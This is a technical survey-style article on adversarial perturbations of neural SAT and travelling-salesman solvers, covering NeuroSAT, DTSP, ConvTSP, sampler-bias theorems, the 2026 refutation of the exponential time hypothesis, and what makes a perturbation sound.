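# Adversarial perturbations of SAT and travelling salesman instances, and what they show about neural solvers

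## The two problems and the networks trained to solve them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a trained neural network give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, a few faint changes to the pixels of a photograph make a network mislabel it after labelling the original correctly. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to two old computer science problems, Boolean satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*. Other researchers had recently trained neural solvers for both problems, which are networks that take a problem instance and output an answer. These solvers scored well on new instances from the generators that had produced their training data. Each instance has a mathematically correct answer that does not depend on human judgement,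 so these problems are a good place to test whether a network has learned a general method or only the regularities of one dataset.

### Satisfiability

A Boolean formula combines variables that can each be true or false. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes the whole formula true. Solvers usually take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals by OR, and a CNF formula joins clauses by AND. An assignment satisfies a CNF formula exactly when every clause contains at least one true literal.

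Geisler and colleagues give the example (v1 or v2 or not v3) and (v1 or v3). If v1 is true, both clauses are true whatever values the other two variables take, which gives four solutions. If v1 is false, the second clause forces v3 to be true and the first then forces v2 to be true, which gives a fifth. The other three of the eight assignments fail. A formula with only two variables can be unsatisfiable. In (a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b), each of the four possible assignments breaks exactly one clause.

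It is easier to check that a formula is satisfiable than that it is unsatisfiable. Given a satisfying assignment, one pass through the clauses confirms it. Proving unsatisfiability means ruling out every assignment, and 40 variables already allow about a trillion. A solver can often shorten that work by deriving a contradiction logically, but the derivation may still be enormous. A standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n+1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole among n holes. A counting argument proves it immediately, but its proofs in weak systems of propositional logic are exponentially long (Go Check Yourself, *Complexity theory and proof complexity*, 2026). Nobody knows whether any proof system gives every unsatisfiable formula a short refutation.

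That question belongs to the theory of NP, the class of yes/no problems in which every yes has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow reviewed its status in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

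That question remains open, but in October 2026 OpenAI refuted a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT (SAT with three literals to a clause) needs time 2^(cn) on n variables for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it. The new running times are still far from polynomial, and according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the OpenAI algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, whose best exact algorithms take roughly 2^n steps. Fortnow does not expect a change in practice either, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

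Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A CDCL solver tries values for variables, works out their consequences, and when it reaches a contradiction, adds a clause that prevents it from repeating the mistake. Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, class CDCL as a complete method, meaning that in principle it either finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. Incomplete methods, such as local search from a random starting assignment, can find a satisfying assignment but can't prove that none exists. Complete solvers can handle practical formulas with millions of variables, even though SAT is hard in the worst case.

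### The travelling salesman problem

An instance of the travelling salesman problem (TSP) consists of a set of cities and the distance between each pair. The task is to find the shortest tour, a route that visits every city once and returns to its start. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10^16 tours. The networks below mostly work on random points in a square with straight-line distances, a special case that is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

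The problem also has a yes/no form, which is to decide whether a given set of cities has a tour within a target cost C. As with SAT, a yes is easier to check than a no. Any tour within the target proves a yes, and it can be checked by adding up its distances. Proving a no requires showing that every possible tour exceeds the target. For the same reason, it is hard to certify that a tour is the shortest, even though its length is easy to measure. For that, the researchers who trained the networks used Concorde, a conventional solver that combines linear programming with a systematic search.

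For a network that outputs a tour, the usual yardstick is the optimality gap, the excess length as a fraction of the shortest length:

gap = (length of the network's tour − length of the shortest tour) / length of the shortest tour.

A tour of length 5.1 where the best is 5.0 has a gap of 2%.

### NeuroSAT and its training pairs

Geisler and colleagues tested three networks, all from 2018 and 2019. The SAT network is NeuroSAT, which Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. It represents a formula as a graph with one node for each literal (two per variable) and one for each clause. One kind of edge joins each literal to the clauses that contain it, and another joins each literal to its negation.

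Every node carries a list of 128 numbers, its embedding. All literals begin with the same embedding, and so do all clauses, so at first the network has only the wiring of the graph to go on. A round of message passing has two steps:

1. Each clause adds up the messages from its literals and updates its embedding.
2. Each literal adds up the messages from its clauses, takes in the embedding of its negation, and updates its own.

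Small trained networks compute the messages and the updates. All clauses share one set of these networks, and all literals share a second set. After 26 rounds, another small network turns each literal's embedding into a single number, called its vote. The average of the votes, squashed to between 0 and 1, is the model's estimate of the probability that the formula is satisfiable.

Renaming the variables, reordering the clauses, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout the formula cannot change whether the formula is satisfiable, and because of this design, none of these changes alters NeuroSAT's output either. The trained parameters do not depend on the size of the formula, so the network can run on larger formulas and for more rounds than it did in training.

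Selsam and colleagues point out that it is easy to make a dataset in which crude statistics reveal whether a formula is satisfiable. Large random 3-SAT formulas, for instance, go from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable at around 4.27 clauses per variable, so if this ratio varied widely across a dataset, a network could do well by counting clauses. To prevent such shortcuts, they generated their training formulas in pairs.

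The generator adds random clauses one at a time, averaging a little over four literals each, and runs the conventional solver MiniSat after each addition. It stops at the first clause that makes the formula unsatisfiable. That formula is one half of the pair. The generator makes the other half by negating a single literal in the last clause, which always makes the formula satisfiable. Any assignment that satisfies all the earlier clauses must make every literal in the last clause false, since the original formula is unsatisfiable. Negating one of those literals therefore makes the last clause true under that assignment and leaves the earlier clauses unchanged.

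Geisler and colleagues describe the satisfiable formula differently, as the one left after omitting the last clause, though they also report reusing the original generation strategy. Omitting the clause would also restore satisfiability, but it would always make the unsatisfiable formula one clause longer than its partner, which is a faint statistical cue. Flipping a literal changes neither the number of clauses nor their lengths. At 40 variables the formulas have almost 200 clauses, and the two formulas in a pair differ in one literal occurrence out of about a thousand. Selsam and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on a plain encoding of the clauses, without the graph, and it could not get past 50% accuracy even on its own training set.

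NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas from this generator, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones but only 73% of the satisfiable ones. On a typical satisfiable formula, the votes weakly favour "unsatisfiable" for several rounds, then switch within a few rounds to a confident "satisfiable". The literal embeddings then form two clusters, and reading one cluster as true and the other as false gives a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. Selsam and colleagues concluded that the network searches for a solution and outputs "satisfiable" only once it has found one. Such a search goes well beyond statistical classification, and it is the strongest reason to expect NeuroSAT to work on unfamiliar formulas. When they tested this on graph problems such as colouring and clique detection, encoded as formulas, they recovered solutions for 85% of the satisfiable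 ones after running the network for 512 rounds.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Selsam and colleagues trained the same architecture on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of a few small contradictory sets of clauses. The network classified the test set perfectly, apparently by recognising those sets. The researchers saw no evidence that it had learned a general procedure for proving unsatisfiability, and thought it was probably memorising particular subgraphs. So the same architecture can learn either to search or to detect patterns, depending on its training data.

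### Two networks for tours

*Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems* (Prates, Avelar and colleagues, 2018) presents a network for the yes/no form of the TSP. Geisler and colleagues call this network DTSP. It adapts NeuroSAT's design to a problem that includes numbers. Cities and edges both have embeddings, and each edge starts from two numbers, its length and the target cost C. Cities and edges exchange messages for 32 rounds, and then the network averages votes from the edges into a probability of yes.

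The training data again come in pairs. Prates and colleagues scattered 20 to 40 random points in a square, computed the optimal cost C* with Concorde, and asked about the same points twice, with a target of 1.02 C* (the right answer is yes) and with a target of 0.98 C* (the right answer is no). The network answered 80% of such questions correctly on new instances. Without retraining, it scored 66% when the targets were 1% from the optimum, 98% at 5% and 100% at 10%. Its bias was the opposite of NeuroSAT's, since its average output favoured yes when the target was exactly the optimal cost.

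DTSP never produces a tour, so there is nothing to verify its yes answers. A network could get many of these questions right by estimating the typical length of the best tour through random points. That length is known to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of cities. Prates and colleagues suspected that this relationship influenced the network's outputs, because with targets near the optimum the network leaned further towards yes on larger instances. It is hard to tell from accuracy on random points alone whether the network does anything closer to a search.

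Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019) introduced ConvTSP, which outputs a tour, in *An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem*. Its 30-layer graph network takes the cities' coordinates, the distances between them, and a marker for which cities are among each other's 20 nearest neighbours. For every pair of cities, the network outputs a probability that the edge between them is on the best tour. They trained it on a million instances for each problem size, using Concorde's optimal tours as labels.

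The network scores each edge separately, so the most probable edges taken together may leave one city with three connections and another with one. A decoding step uses the probabilities to build a valid tour. Greedy decoding starts at one city and keeps moving along the most probable edge to a city not yet on the route. Beam search keeps many partial routes at once, 1,280 in this case. With beam search, Joshi and colleagues got the average optimality gap down to 0.01% for 50 cities and 1.39% for 100. Geisler and colleagues used greedy decoding in their tests. Because any tour that ConvTSP produces is valid, it can also answer the yes/no question. A yes is always correct, and it errs only when it misses a tour that exists.

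### Training without labels

All three networks learned from answers that a conventional solver had computed. This limits the training data to instances that are practical to solve and, as later work showed, can bias the data. Reinforcement learning does not need solved instances, because the length of a tour is easy to compute and can serve as the reward. The best-known network trained this way is POMO (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020), which builds a tour one city at a time, choosing each next city from a probability distribution that depends on the route so far. For each training instance, it builds many tours, each from a different starting city. Training then raises the probability of the choices behind tours that were shorter than the group's average and lowers it for the longer ones, so the average serves in place of a label for that instance.

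POMO reached a gap of 0.14% on 100 cities. To solve a map, it builds a tour from every starting city and keeps the shortest, and it can repeat this on eight rotated and mirrored copies of the map. *UCPO* (2025), a later paper on learned optimisation, credits this combination with significantly improving the solutions. Rotating or mirroring a map does not change its best tour, so a network that had fully learned the geometry would gain nothing from the copies. POMO's training scheme is still used, for instance in *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026).

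Some SAT networks are also trained without labels. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) introduced QuerySAT, which proposes an assignment at each step, measures how far it is from satisfying the clauses, and feeds the result into the next step. Neither line of work yet matches conventional methods. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) compared solvers on random formulas of up to 256 variables, counting only those that at least one method could solve. On 3-SAT, a NeuroSAT retrained without labels solved 84% and QuerySAT 92%, against 99.98% for a classical local search. On 4-SAT, the figures were 48%, 67% and 95%. They let the networks run for more rounds on larger formulas, which helped NeuroSAT considerably, so limiting this kind of network to 26 rounds understates what it can do.

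### Clean and adversarial accuracy

The scores above are clean accuracies or clean gaps, measured on instances as the generator produced them. Adversarial accuracy is the share of correct answers on instances altered to make the network fail. A large drop from clean to adversarial accuracy means that the clean score made the network look better than it is. Geisler and colleagues found that all three of their networks were sensitive to small alterations.

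The method comes from image recognition, where Geisler and colleagues trace it to work that Szegedy and others published in 2014. An image is a list of pixel values, and the attacker can compute how a slight change in each value would affect the network's error. The attacker repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the error, while keeping the total change below a limit r. If r is small enough, a person can't see any difference between the two pictures. The attacker then assumes that the original label is still correct and counts any other answer as a mistake.

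That assumption rests on human eyesight rather than proof, and it fails when r is large enough for the picture to turn grey or show something else. It is reasonable for small changes to photographs, because what a picture shows does not depend on a few faint pixels. In a formula, however, even a small change can reverse the answer. The two members of a NeuroSAT training pair differ in one literal among a thousand and have opposite answers, so an attacker who flipped that literal and kept the old label would count a correct answer as an error.

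## Why solved training instances are a biased sample

An attacker who alters a formula needs to know the correct answer to the altered version, and people who make training data need to know the answers to millions of instances. One way to get these answers is to draw instances at random and run a conventional solver on each. NeuroSAT and DTSP were trained on instances labelled this way. The method works at 40 variables, but in the worst case the running time of every known complete solver grows faster than any polynomial. Faster methods mostly avoid the solver, either by building each instance around a known answer or by rewriting a few solved instances in ways that cannot change the answer.

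Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, any polynomial-time generator of solved instances draws them from an easier problem than the one the network is supposed to learn.

### Samplers

The proof treats a yes/no problem as a set L of strings, those for which the answer is yes. For SAT, L is the set of satisfiable formulas. Yehuda and colleagues then define:

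- A positive sampler is a randomised procedure that takes a length n and outputs a string of that length in L, or reports that there is none.
- A negative sampler does the same for strings outside L.
- A sampler uses one or the other and outputs the string together with its label, which must always be correct.

A sampler is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in n. It is complete if, for every large enough n, it outputs every string of length n with nonzero probability. A procedure that only draws random 3-CNF formulas is not a sampler, because it does not label them.

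One can sample satisfiable formulas efficiently by choosing a random assignment, then drawing random clauses and keeping only those that the assignment makes true. This procedure can produce any satisfiable formula, since it may choose one of that formula's solutions as the assignment. For unsatisfiable formulas, one could start from a small contradiction, such as the four clauses on two variables in the earlier example, and add random clauses. The labels would always be correct, but the procedure would miss every unsatisfiable formula that does not contain such a set of four clauses. Adding more kinds of contradiction to the starting list would help, and the theorem is about whether any such improvement can cover every unsatisfiable formula.

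### The random bits as a certificate

The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate, as every "yes" answer does in NP. SAT is in NP, and it is in coNP only if every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate of unsatisfiability. NP and coNP would then be equal, because every NP problem can be translated into SAT. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, and the theorem assumes that they do.

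Suppose an efficient sampler outputs a formula w with the label "unsatisfiable", and let z be the sequence of coin tosses it used.

1. The sampler runs in polynomial time, so it made at most polynomially many tosses, and z is short.
2. A checker that receives w and z can run the sampler again, using the next bit of z wherever the sampler would toss a coin.
3. If this run ends with w and the label "unsatisfiable", the checker accepts. The sampler never mislabels anything, so w really is unsatisfiable.

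The same steps work for the label "satisfiable". Every instance that the sampler can output therefore has a short certificate for its label, whichever label that is, and in this sense labelling the sampler's output is in both NP and coNP. The checker works only for strings that the sampler can produce. Nobody has to know z, because a certificate only has to exist, and the network is given w without z.

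Unless NP equals coNP, no efficient sampler for SAT is complete, because a complete one would give every unsatisfiable formula such a certificate. Yehuda and colleagues derive their first theorem from a closely related result about procedures for constructing test cases, which Sanchis proved in 1990.

The argument extends to any NP-hard problem L. Because L is NP-hard, some polynomial-time translation turns each formula into an instance of L with the same answer. If a sampler for L could output every translated formula, the coin tosses that produced a "no" instance would certify that the original formula is unsatisfiable, and again NP would equal coNP. Every translation must therefore send some formulas to instances that the sampler cannot produce. So L has no efficient complete sampler, and the part of L that a sampler can reach is not NP-hard.

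For SAT, the gap must be among unsatisfiable formulas, because the planted-assignment method can already generate every satisfiable one. It is not known whether every problem in NP has an efficient sampler that can generate all of its positive instances. Yehuda and colleagues note that finding a problem in NP without such a sampler would prove that P and NP differ.

The theorem still applies when a generator makes new instances by rewriting solved ones, called seeds. The coin tosses now record which seed the generator picked and which rewrites it applied, and if the stock of seeds is fixed, a checker can look up the seed's label in a table. If someone has to solve new seeds for each larger instance size, the whole process is no longer polynomial, and the proof needs a somewhat stronger assumption than NP ≠ coNP.

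### Easier does not mean easy

Yehuda and colleagues call the sampled problem "strictly easier" than the original, which here means only that it is not NP-hard. A problem in both NP and coNP may still have no practical algorithm. One example is deciding whether a number N has a prime factor below k. The full list of N's prime factors certifies either answer, since primality is quick to check, but RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can find that list when N is the product of two large primes. Solved instances are still easy to make, by choosing the primes first and multiplying them.

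Cryptography depends on instances that are easy to generate with their answers but hard to solve without them. The same method gives a sampler for SAT. The sampler encrypts a random bit with a public-key scheme that always decrypts correctly, then writes a formula stating that some choice of the scheme's random bits would encrypt a 1 to the same ciphertext. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the hidden bit is 1. The sampler is efficient and produces both labels equally often, but a network that labelled the formulas noticeably better than chance would break the encryption. In November 2026, Fortnow asked on the blog Computational Complexity what P = NP would still allow that other methods do not, and the one exception he made was breaking codes.

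The theorem therefore gives no useful upper limit on how hard efficiently sampled data can be. Encryption formulas would be poor training data because they are too hard for a network to learn anything from, whereas the usual concern is that training instances are too easy.

### A language with the label in its first bit

At the other extreme, sampled instances might be trivial. Yehuda and colleagues give an artificial example in which every efficient sampler leaks the label. It starts from an NP-hard language L1 that efficient procedures almost never hit, so that the chance of their output being in L1 shrinks to zero as the strings get longer. They then define a second language, L0, which contains

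- every string 1u where u is not in L1, and
- every string 0v where v is in L1.

Removing the first bit of any long string from an efficient sampler for L0 leaves a string that is almost certainly not in L1, because an efficient procedure produced it. In that case, the full string is in L0 if its first bit is 1 and not in L0 if its first bit is 0. A network could therefore score close to 100% on the sampler's strings by reading only the first bit. The same rule can fail badly on strings the sampler cannot produce. L0 as a whole would still be hard, because one can test whether a string is in L1 by putting a 0 in front of it and testing whether the result is in L0.

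The first bit here is a spurious feature, meaning a property that predicts the label in one dataset but not in the problem as a whole. Length is a more ordinary example, if a generator happens to make its positive instances shorter than its negative ones. Lample and Charton generated pairs of functions and their integrals for work on symbolic integration, and Davis pointed out in 2019 that the relative sizes of the two functions could leak information in this way. A sample can also be biased toward an easy special case. If a generator for the clique problem produces only planar graphs (those that can be drawn without crossing edges), a network could learn a method that is correct for planar graphs and useless elsewhere.

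The proof for the L0 example has a gap, because the appendix never shows that L1 is NP-hard. To build L1, Yehuda and colleagues list all randomised programs and define a procedure P that picks one of the first g(n) at random, where g grows very slowly, and runs it for slightly more than polynomial time. Every efficient program is eventually among the first g(n), so P produces any given output at least 1/g(n) times as often as that program does. A 2016 theorem by Itsykson and others gives, for infinitely many lengths, a set of strings that P almost never outputs. L1 is the union of these sets, and it is hard to sample because efficient programs almost never output their strings either.

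There is reason to doubt that L0 could be NP-hard. If it were, a polynomial-time translation would turn the encryption formulas described above into strings with the same answers in L0. Generating and translating the formulas would then be an efficient way to sample from L0, so the first bit of each string would almost always reveal the encrypted bit, unless the translation shrank the formulas drastically. A language with all the properties claimed for L0 would therefore seriously threaten public-key encryption. Yehuda and colleagues conjecture that many NP-hard problems have a milder form of this leak, which remains possible, but L0 does not establish it.

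### The query containment experiment

Yehuda and colleagues also ran an experiment on conjunctive query containment, an NP-complete problem from database theory. A conjunctive query is a list of conditions, each of which matches rows with a certain pattern in one of the database's tables. The condition R1(x, x, y), for example, matches rows of table R1 whose first two entries are equal. A query q contains a query p if q returns everything p returns, on every possible database. So R1(x, y, z), which matches every row of R1, contains R1(x, x, y).

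They first drew a seed set of random query pairs and labelled it with Vampire, an automated theorem prover. The pairs came from a distribution they call μ, which draws yes and no pairs by the same process and in about equal numbers. Its two parameters are the numbers of conditions in the two queries, p and q. To balance it, they used the number of conditions per variable to measure how constrained each query was, and found by trial that about half of the pairs were positive when q's ratio was roughly 2/15 of p's.

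Each seed then produced 99 more pairs through a chain of rewrites, with up to three at each step. The permitted rewrites depended on the label:

| If q contains p | If q does not contain p |
|---|---|
| add a condition to p | add a condition to q |
| delete a condition from q | |
| merge two variables in p | merge two variables in q |
| split a variable in q into two | split a variable in p into two |
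| reorder the conditions of either | reorder the conditions of either |

Each of these is safe. Adding a condition to p, for instance, can only reduce what p returns, so q still contains it.

The network processed each query token by token through two recurrent layers, subtracted one query's vector from the other's, and converted the difference into a probability. Yehuda and colleagues trained five copies on 15 million pairs each. The copies averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 test pairs made by the same procedure from new seeds.

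They then tested the networks on two sets that the theorem prover had labelled in full, with no rewriting. The first was all 537,477,120 pairs in which both queries have two conditions, and the second was 250,000 pairs from μ(10,8), with ten conditions in p and eight in q. Accuracy fell on the first set and fell further on the second. The second set is the better test because it has about as many yes pairs as no pairs, whereas a program that always answered "no" would score above 90% on the first. Replacing the recurrent layers with transformers made no meaningful difference.

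Yehuda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to exploit some property of the generator, but they did not identify it. The property may be a difference between the two queries in length and in how often their variables repeat. In the table, rewrites of yes pairs lengthen p, shorten q, and leave p with fewer variables and q with more, while rewrites of no pairs lengthen q and change the variable counts in the opposite direction. After dozens of steps, these differences could reveal many of the labels. Unmodified pairs from μ lack this cue by design, and the networks did worst on them.

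Other factors may have contributed to the drop in accuracy. The μ(10,8) pairs are at the top of the size range, so size may explain some of it. The set of small pairs has far fewer yes answers than the training data did, which can lower accuracy on its own. Yehuda and colleagues also did not train the same network on solver-labelled pairs alone, which would have shown whether it could learn the problem from better data. The experiment is good evidence that a test set made like the training set can make a network look better than it is, but weaker evidence that the rewrites alone caused the drop.

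### Where the theorem stops

The experiment does not depend on the theorem, which strictly speaking does not apply to it. The experiment's queries have at most ten conditions over a fixed set of symbols, so there are finitely many of them, while the theorem concerns instances that grow without limit. At any fixed size, one could in principle solve every instance and store the answers. Yehuda and colleagues cite NeuroSAT's training data as a case of data augmentation, but its generator ran MiniSat after every added clause, so it was not an efficient sampler in their sense. Nor were the generators for DTSP and ConvTSP, which relied on Concorde.

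Labelling instances with a solver does not remove bias, however. NeuroSAT's generator stopped at the first clause that made a formula unsatisfiable, so every unsatisfiable formula in its training data becomes satisfiable again if its last clause is removed. A formula with two separate contradictions, on different variables, therefore never appears. Complexity theory did not require Selsam and colleagues to generate formulas this way.

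Completeness is also a poor match for the usual measure, test accuracy, which is an average over some distribution. A sampler is incomplete if it misses just one string at each of infinitely many lengths, and the missing instances might be so rare that no random test would include one. Conversely, a complete sampler might give the interesting instances so little probability that no training run would include them. Yehuda and colleagues describe efficient samplers as "hopelessly biased", which is stronger than what they prove. They show that the sampled problem differs from the full one and is not NP-hard, but not how much a network's accuracy would drop between them.

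Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover training without labels, the approach behind POMO and QuerySAT. Testing still requires labels, at least for networks that answer "unsatisfiable", because somebody has to establish which test formulas are unsatisfiable. Yehuda and colleagues also see promise in hybrid systems that contain a conventional solver, and they point out that many applications need only the easier problem. One form of image matching is NP-complete, for example, but neural networks do very well at computer vision.

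The theorem guarantees that a certificate exists for each label, but recovering the certificate may be as hard as breaking a code, so the theorem also does not show that any particular dataset contains a shortcut. Experiments on a specific dataset and trained network are needed to find out whether the dataset has a spurious feature and whether the network relies on it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

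The argument for samplers that use little compute depends on how long it takes to solve instances one by one, and the theoretical estimate of that time changed for 3-SAT in October 2026. The exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, had put it at 2^(cn) or more for n variables, for some c above zero. The known algorithms were consistent with this. The best proven bound was about 1.307^n, or 2^(0.386n), according to the entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* in an online list of open problems.

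The algorithm that OpenAI published takes time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. It works for any fixed clause length, and it counts the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether there are any. The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every c above zero. As Fortnow explained on Computational Complexity, this also refutes the strong exponential time hypothesis, according to which the advantage over trying all 2^n assignments must vanish as clauses get longer. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own refutation on 16 October with no human input, and the result has a formal proof in the proof checker Lean.

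*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of the OpenAI paper's two methods. If 100 variables fell into two groups of 50 with no clause linking them, the solutions for each group could be counted separately and the counts multiplied, which means trying 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. Hard formulas do not split like this, so the algorithm introduces a parameter T that gradually changes which variables a clause depends on. At T = 0 the formula is the original, and at certain other values it nearly splits into small groups. The count is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can calculate it at those values and extrapolate back to T = 0.

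The paper's example is (v1 or v2) and (v2 or v3), which has five solutions. The method replaces v2 with the blend (1 − T)v2 + T·v3 in the second clause only, which makes the count 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "v3 or v3" and no longer contains v2, so the formula splits. The first clause has three solutions and the second has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has slope −2, and following it back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 5. In larger formulas the polynomial has a higher degree, some links between groups remain, and the slopes take a lot of computation. Balancing these difficulties gives a slightly weaker bound than the one above, with (log log n)^2 in place of log log n. The stronger bound comes from the paper's other method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

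None of this reduces the computation needed to produce solved training data in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm behind the main bound tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the proof and found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the guaranteed running time improves on 2^n only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

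In principle, though, a complete sampler that may take subexponential time is now possible. It can draw random 3-CNF formulas, solve each with the new algorithm, and output every formula with its correct label. Under the exponential time hypothesis, labelling formulas this way would have been impossible within such a time limit. Yehuda and colleagues' theorem still holds because it defines efficiency as polynomial time, and the new algorithm is far slower than that. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose relying instead on a weaker conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. They show it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new running time is consistent with that.

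The theorem assumes that NP differs from coNP, which concerns the length of certificates, not the time it takes to find them. A record of the new algorithm's run on an unsatisfiable formula certifies the answer and is asymptotically shorter than 2^(cn), but it is still far longer than any polynomial. Proving that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done. The nearest recent result is on VP versus VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that these two classes differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

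For SAT, the assumption cannot be weakened. If NP and coNP were equal, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate. A sampler could then guess a formula and a certificate at random, output the formula with its label if the certificate was valid, and otherwise output a fixed contradiction. This sampler would be efficient and complete when combined with the planted-assignment method for satisfiable formulas, although almost all of its unsatisfiable output might be that one contradiction.

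## What it means for a perturbation to be sound

Like the generators that rewrite solved instances, an attack on a neural solver starts from an instance with a known answer and edits it so that the new answer is also known. The generators pick their edits at random, whereas an attacker looks for the edits that most increase the network's error. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, use "attacker" for any method of finding instances on which a network does badly, so the attacker need not be a malicious person. They suggest that a logistics company run such a method before it relies on a network, because a few new customers' addresses could happen to form a map that the network handles very poorly.

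### The attack objective

Geisler and colleagues write the attack as a maximisation over altered instances x̃:

maximise ℓ(f_θ(x̃), Ỹ), subject to x̃ ∈ G(x, Y) and Ỹ = h(x̃, x, Y).

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the original instance, and Y is a known solution to it, such as a satisfying assignment or a shortest tour.
- x̃ is the altered instance, and Ỹ is a solution to that.
- f_θ is the trained network, with parameters θ.
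- ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct answer.
- G is the perturbation model, and G(x, Y) is the set of altered instances that the attacker may use.
- h is the rule that works out the new solution from the altered instance, the original instance and the old solution.

Unlike training, the attack keeps θ fixed and changes the instance to raise the loss. In the usual attack on images, h returns the original label. G depends on Y as well as x because the solution can determine which edits are safe. For example, if a known assignment satisfies a clause only through the literal v1, an attacker who relies on that assignment must not delete v1 from the clause.

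G(x, Y) is usually too large to search completely, so Geisler and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which changes the instance in small steps, as in attacks on images. Whenever a step leaves the permitted set, the attack moves the result back into it. After a few hundred steps, it returns the worst instance it has found. It may have missed a worse one, so the measured adversarial accuracy can be higher than the true worst case, but not lower.

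### Soundness and efficiency

A perturbation model is sound if h provably gives a correct answer for every instance in G(x, Y). It is efficient if h runs in polynomial time without calling a solver on the altered instance. Neither property implies the other:

- An attacker could allow every possible edit and run a complete solver on each result. This is sound but not efficient.
- An attacker could flip any literal in a satisfiable formula and keep the label "satisfiable". This is efficient but not sound, since one flipped literal separates the two formulas in a NeuroSAT training pair.

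In *Augment with Care*, Duan, Vaezipoor and colleagues (2022) measured how much unsound edits can harm training. They made two altered copies of each unlabelled formula and trained NeuroSAT's graph network to give the copies similar embeddings. They then trained a linear classifier on 100 labelled formulas to predict satisfiability from the embeddings. On ten-variable formulas from NeuroSAT's generator, the classifier reached 55.6% accuracy when the edits added random clauses and 86.4% when they added the same number of clauses by resolution.

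Resolution combines two clauses such as (a or b) and (not a or c) into (b or c). Any assignment that satisfies the first two also satisfies the new one, so adding it removes no solutions. Adding a random clause may remove the last solution, and the network then learns to treat satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas as alike. Soundness may not explain the whole difference between resolved and random clauses, because resolution also makes consequences of the formula explicit.

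### Why small edits are not enough

The new answer can be hard to find even when the edit is small. Computer scientists study this problem as reoptimisation, in which one is given an instance, an optimal solution to it and a small change, and must find an optimal solution to the changed instance. The task often remains NP-hard, and *Reoptimization of Parameterized Problems* (Böckenhauer, Burjons et al., 2018) outlines a general proof. For SAT, suppose that h could efficiently handle the addition of any single clause. We could then start from a one-clause formula, which is trivial to solve, and add the clauses of any other formula one at a time, applying h after each. A formula with 200 clauses would need 199 applications, so SAT would have a polynomial-time algorithm. The same argument works for maps, starting from three cities and adding the rest one by one.

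*Finding Optimal Solutions With Neighborly Help* (Burjons, Frei and colleagues, 2019) shows that finding a satisfying assignment for a 3-SAT formula is NP-hard even when one already has a satisfying assignment for every version with one clause deleted. The proof translates any 3-SAT formula into another that is satisfiable exactly when the original is, built so that a satisfying assignment is easy to find after any one clause is deleted. The assignments for the smaller formulas are therefore no real help, because one could have computed them anyway.

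Unless P = NP, then, an attack that is both sound and efficient has to exclude some very small edits. The edits it can allow depend on whether the original formula is satisfiable. Deleting a clause from a satisfiable formula keeps it satisfiable, since the old assignment still satisfies the remaining clauses, but adding one may make it unsatisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable when a clause is added, but may become satisfiable when one is deleted. This could be a problem if the altered formulas are used for training, because the type of edit could reveal the label, as may have happened in Yehuda and colleagues' experiment on database queries.

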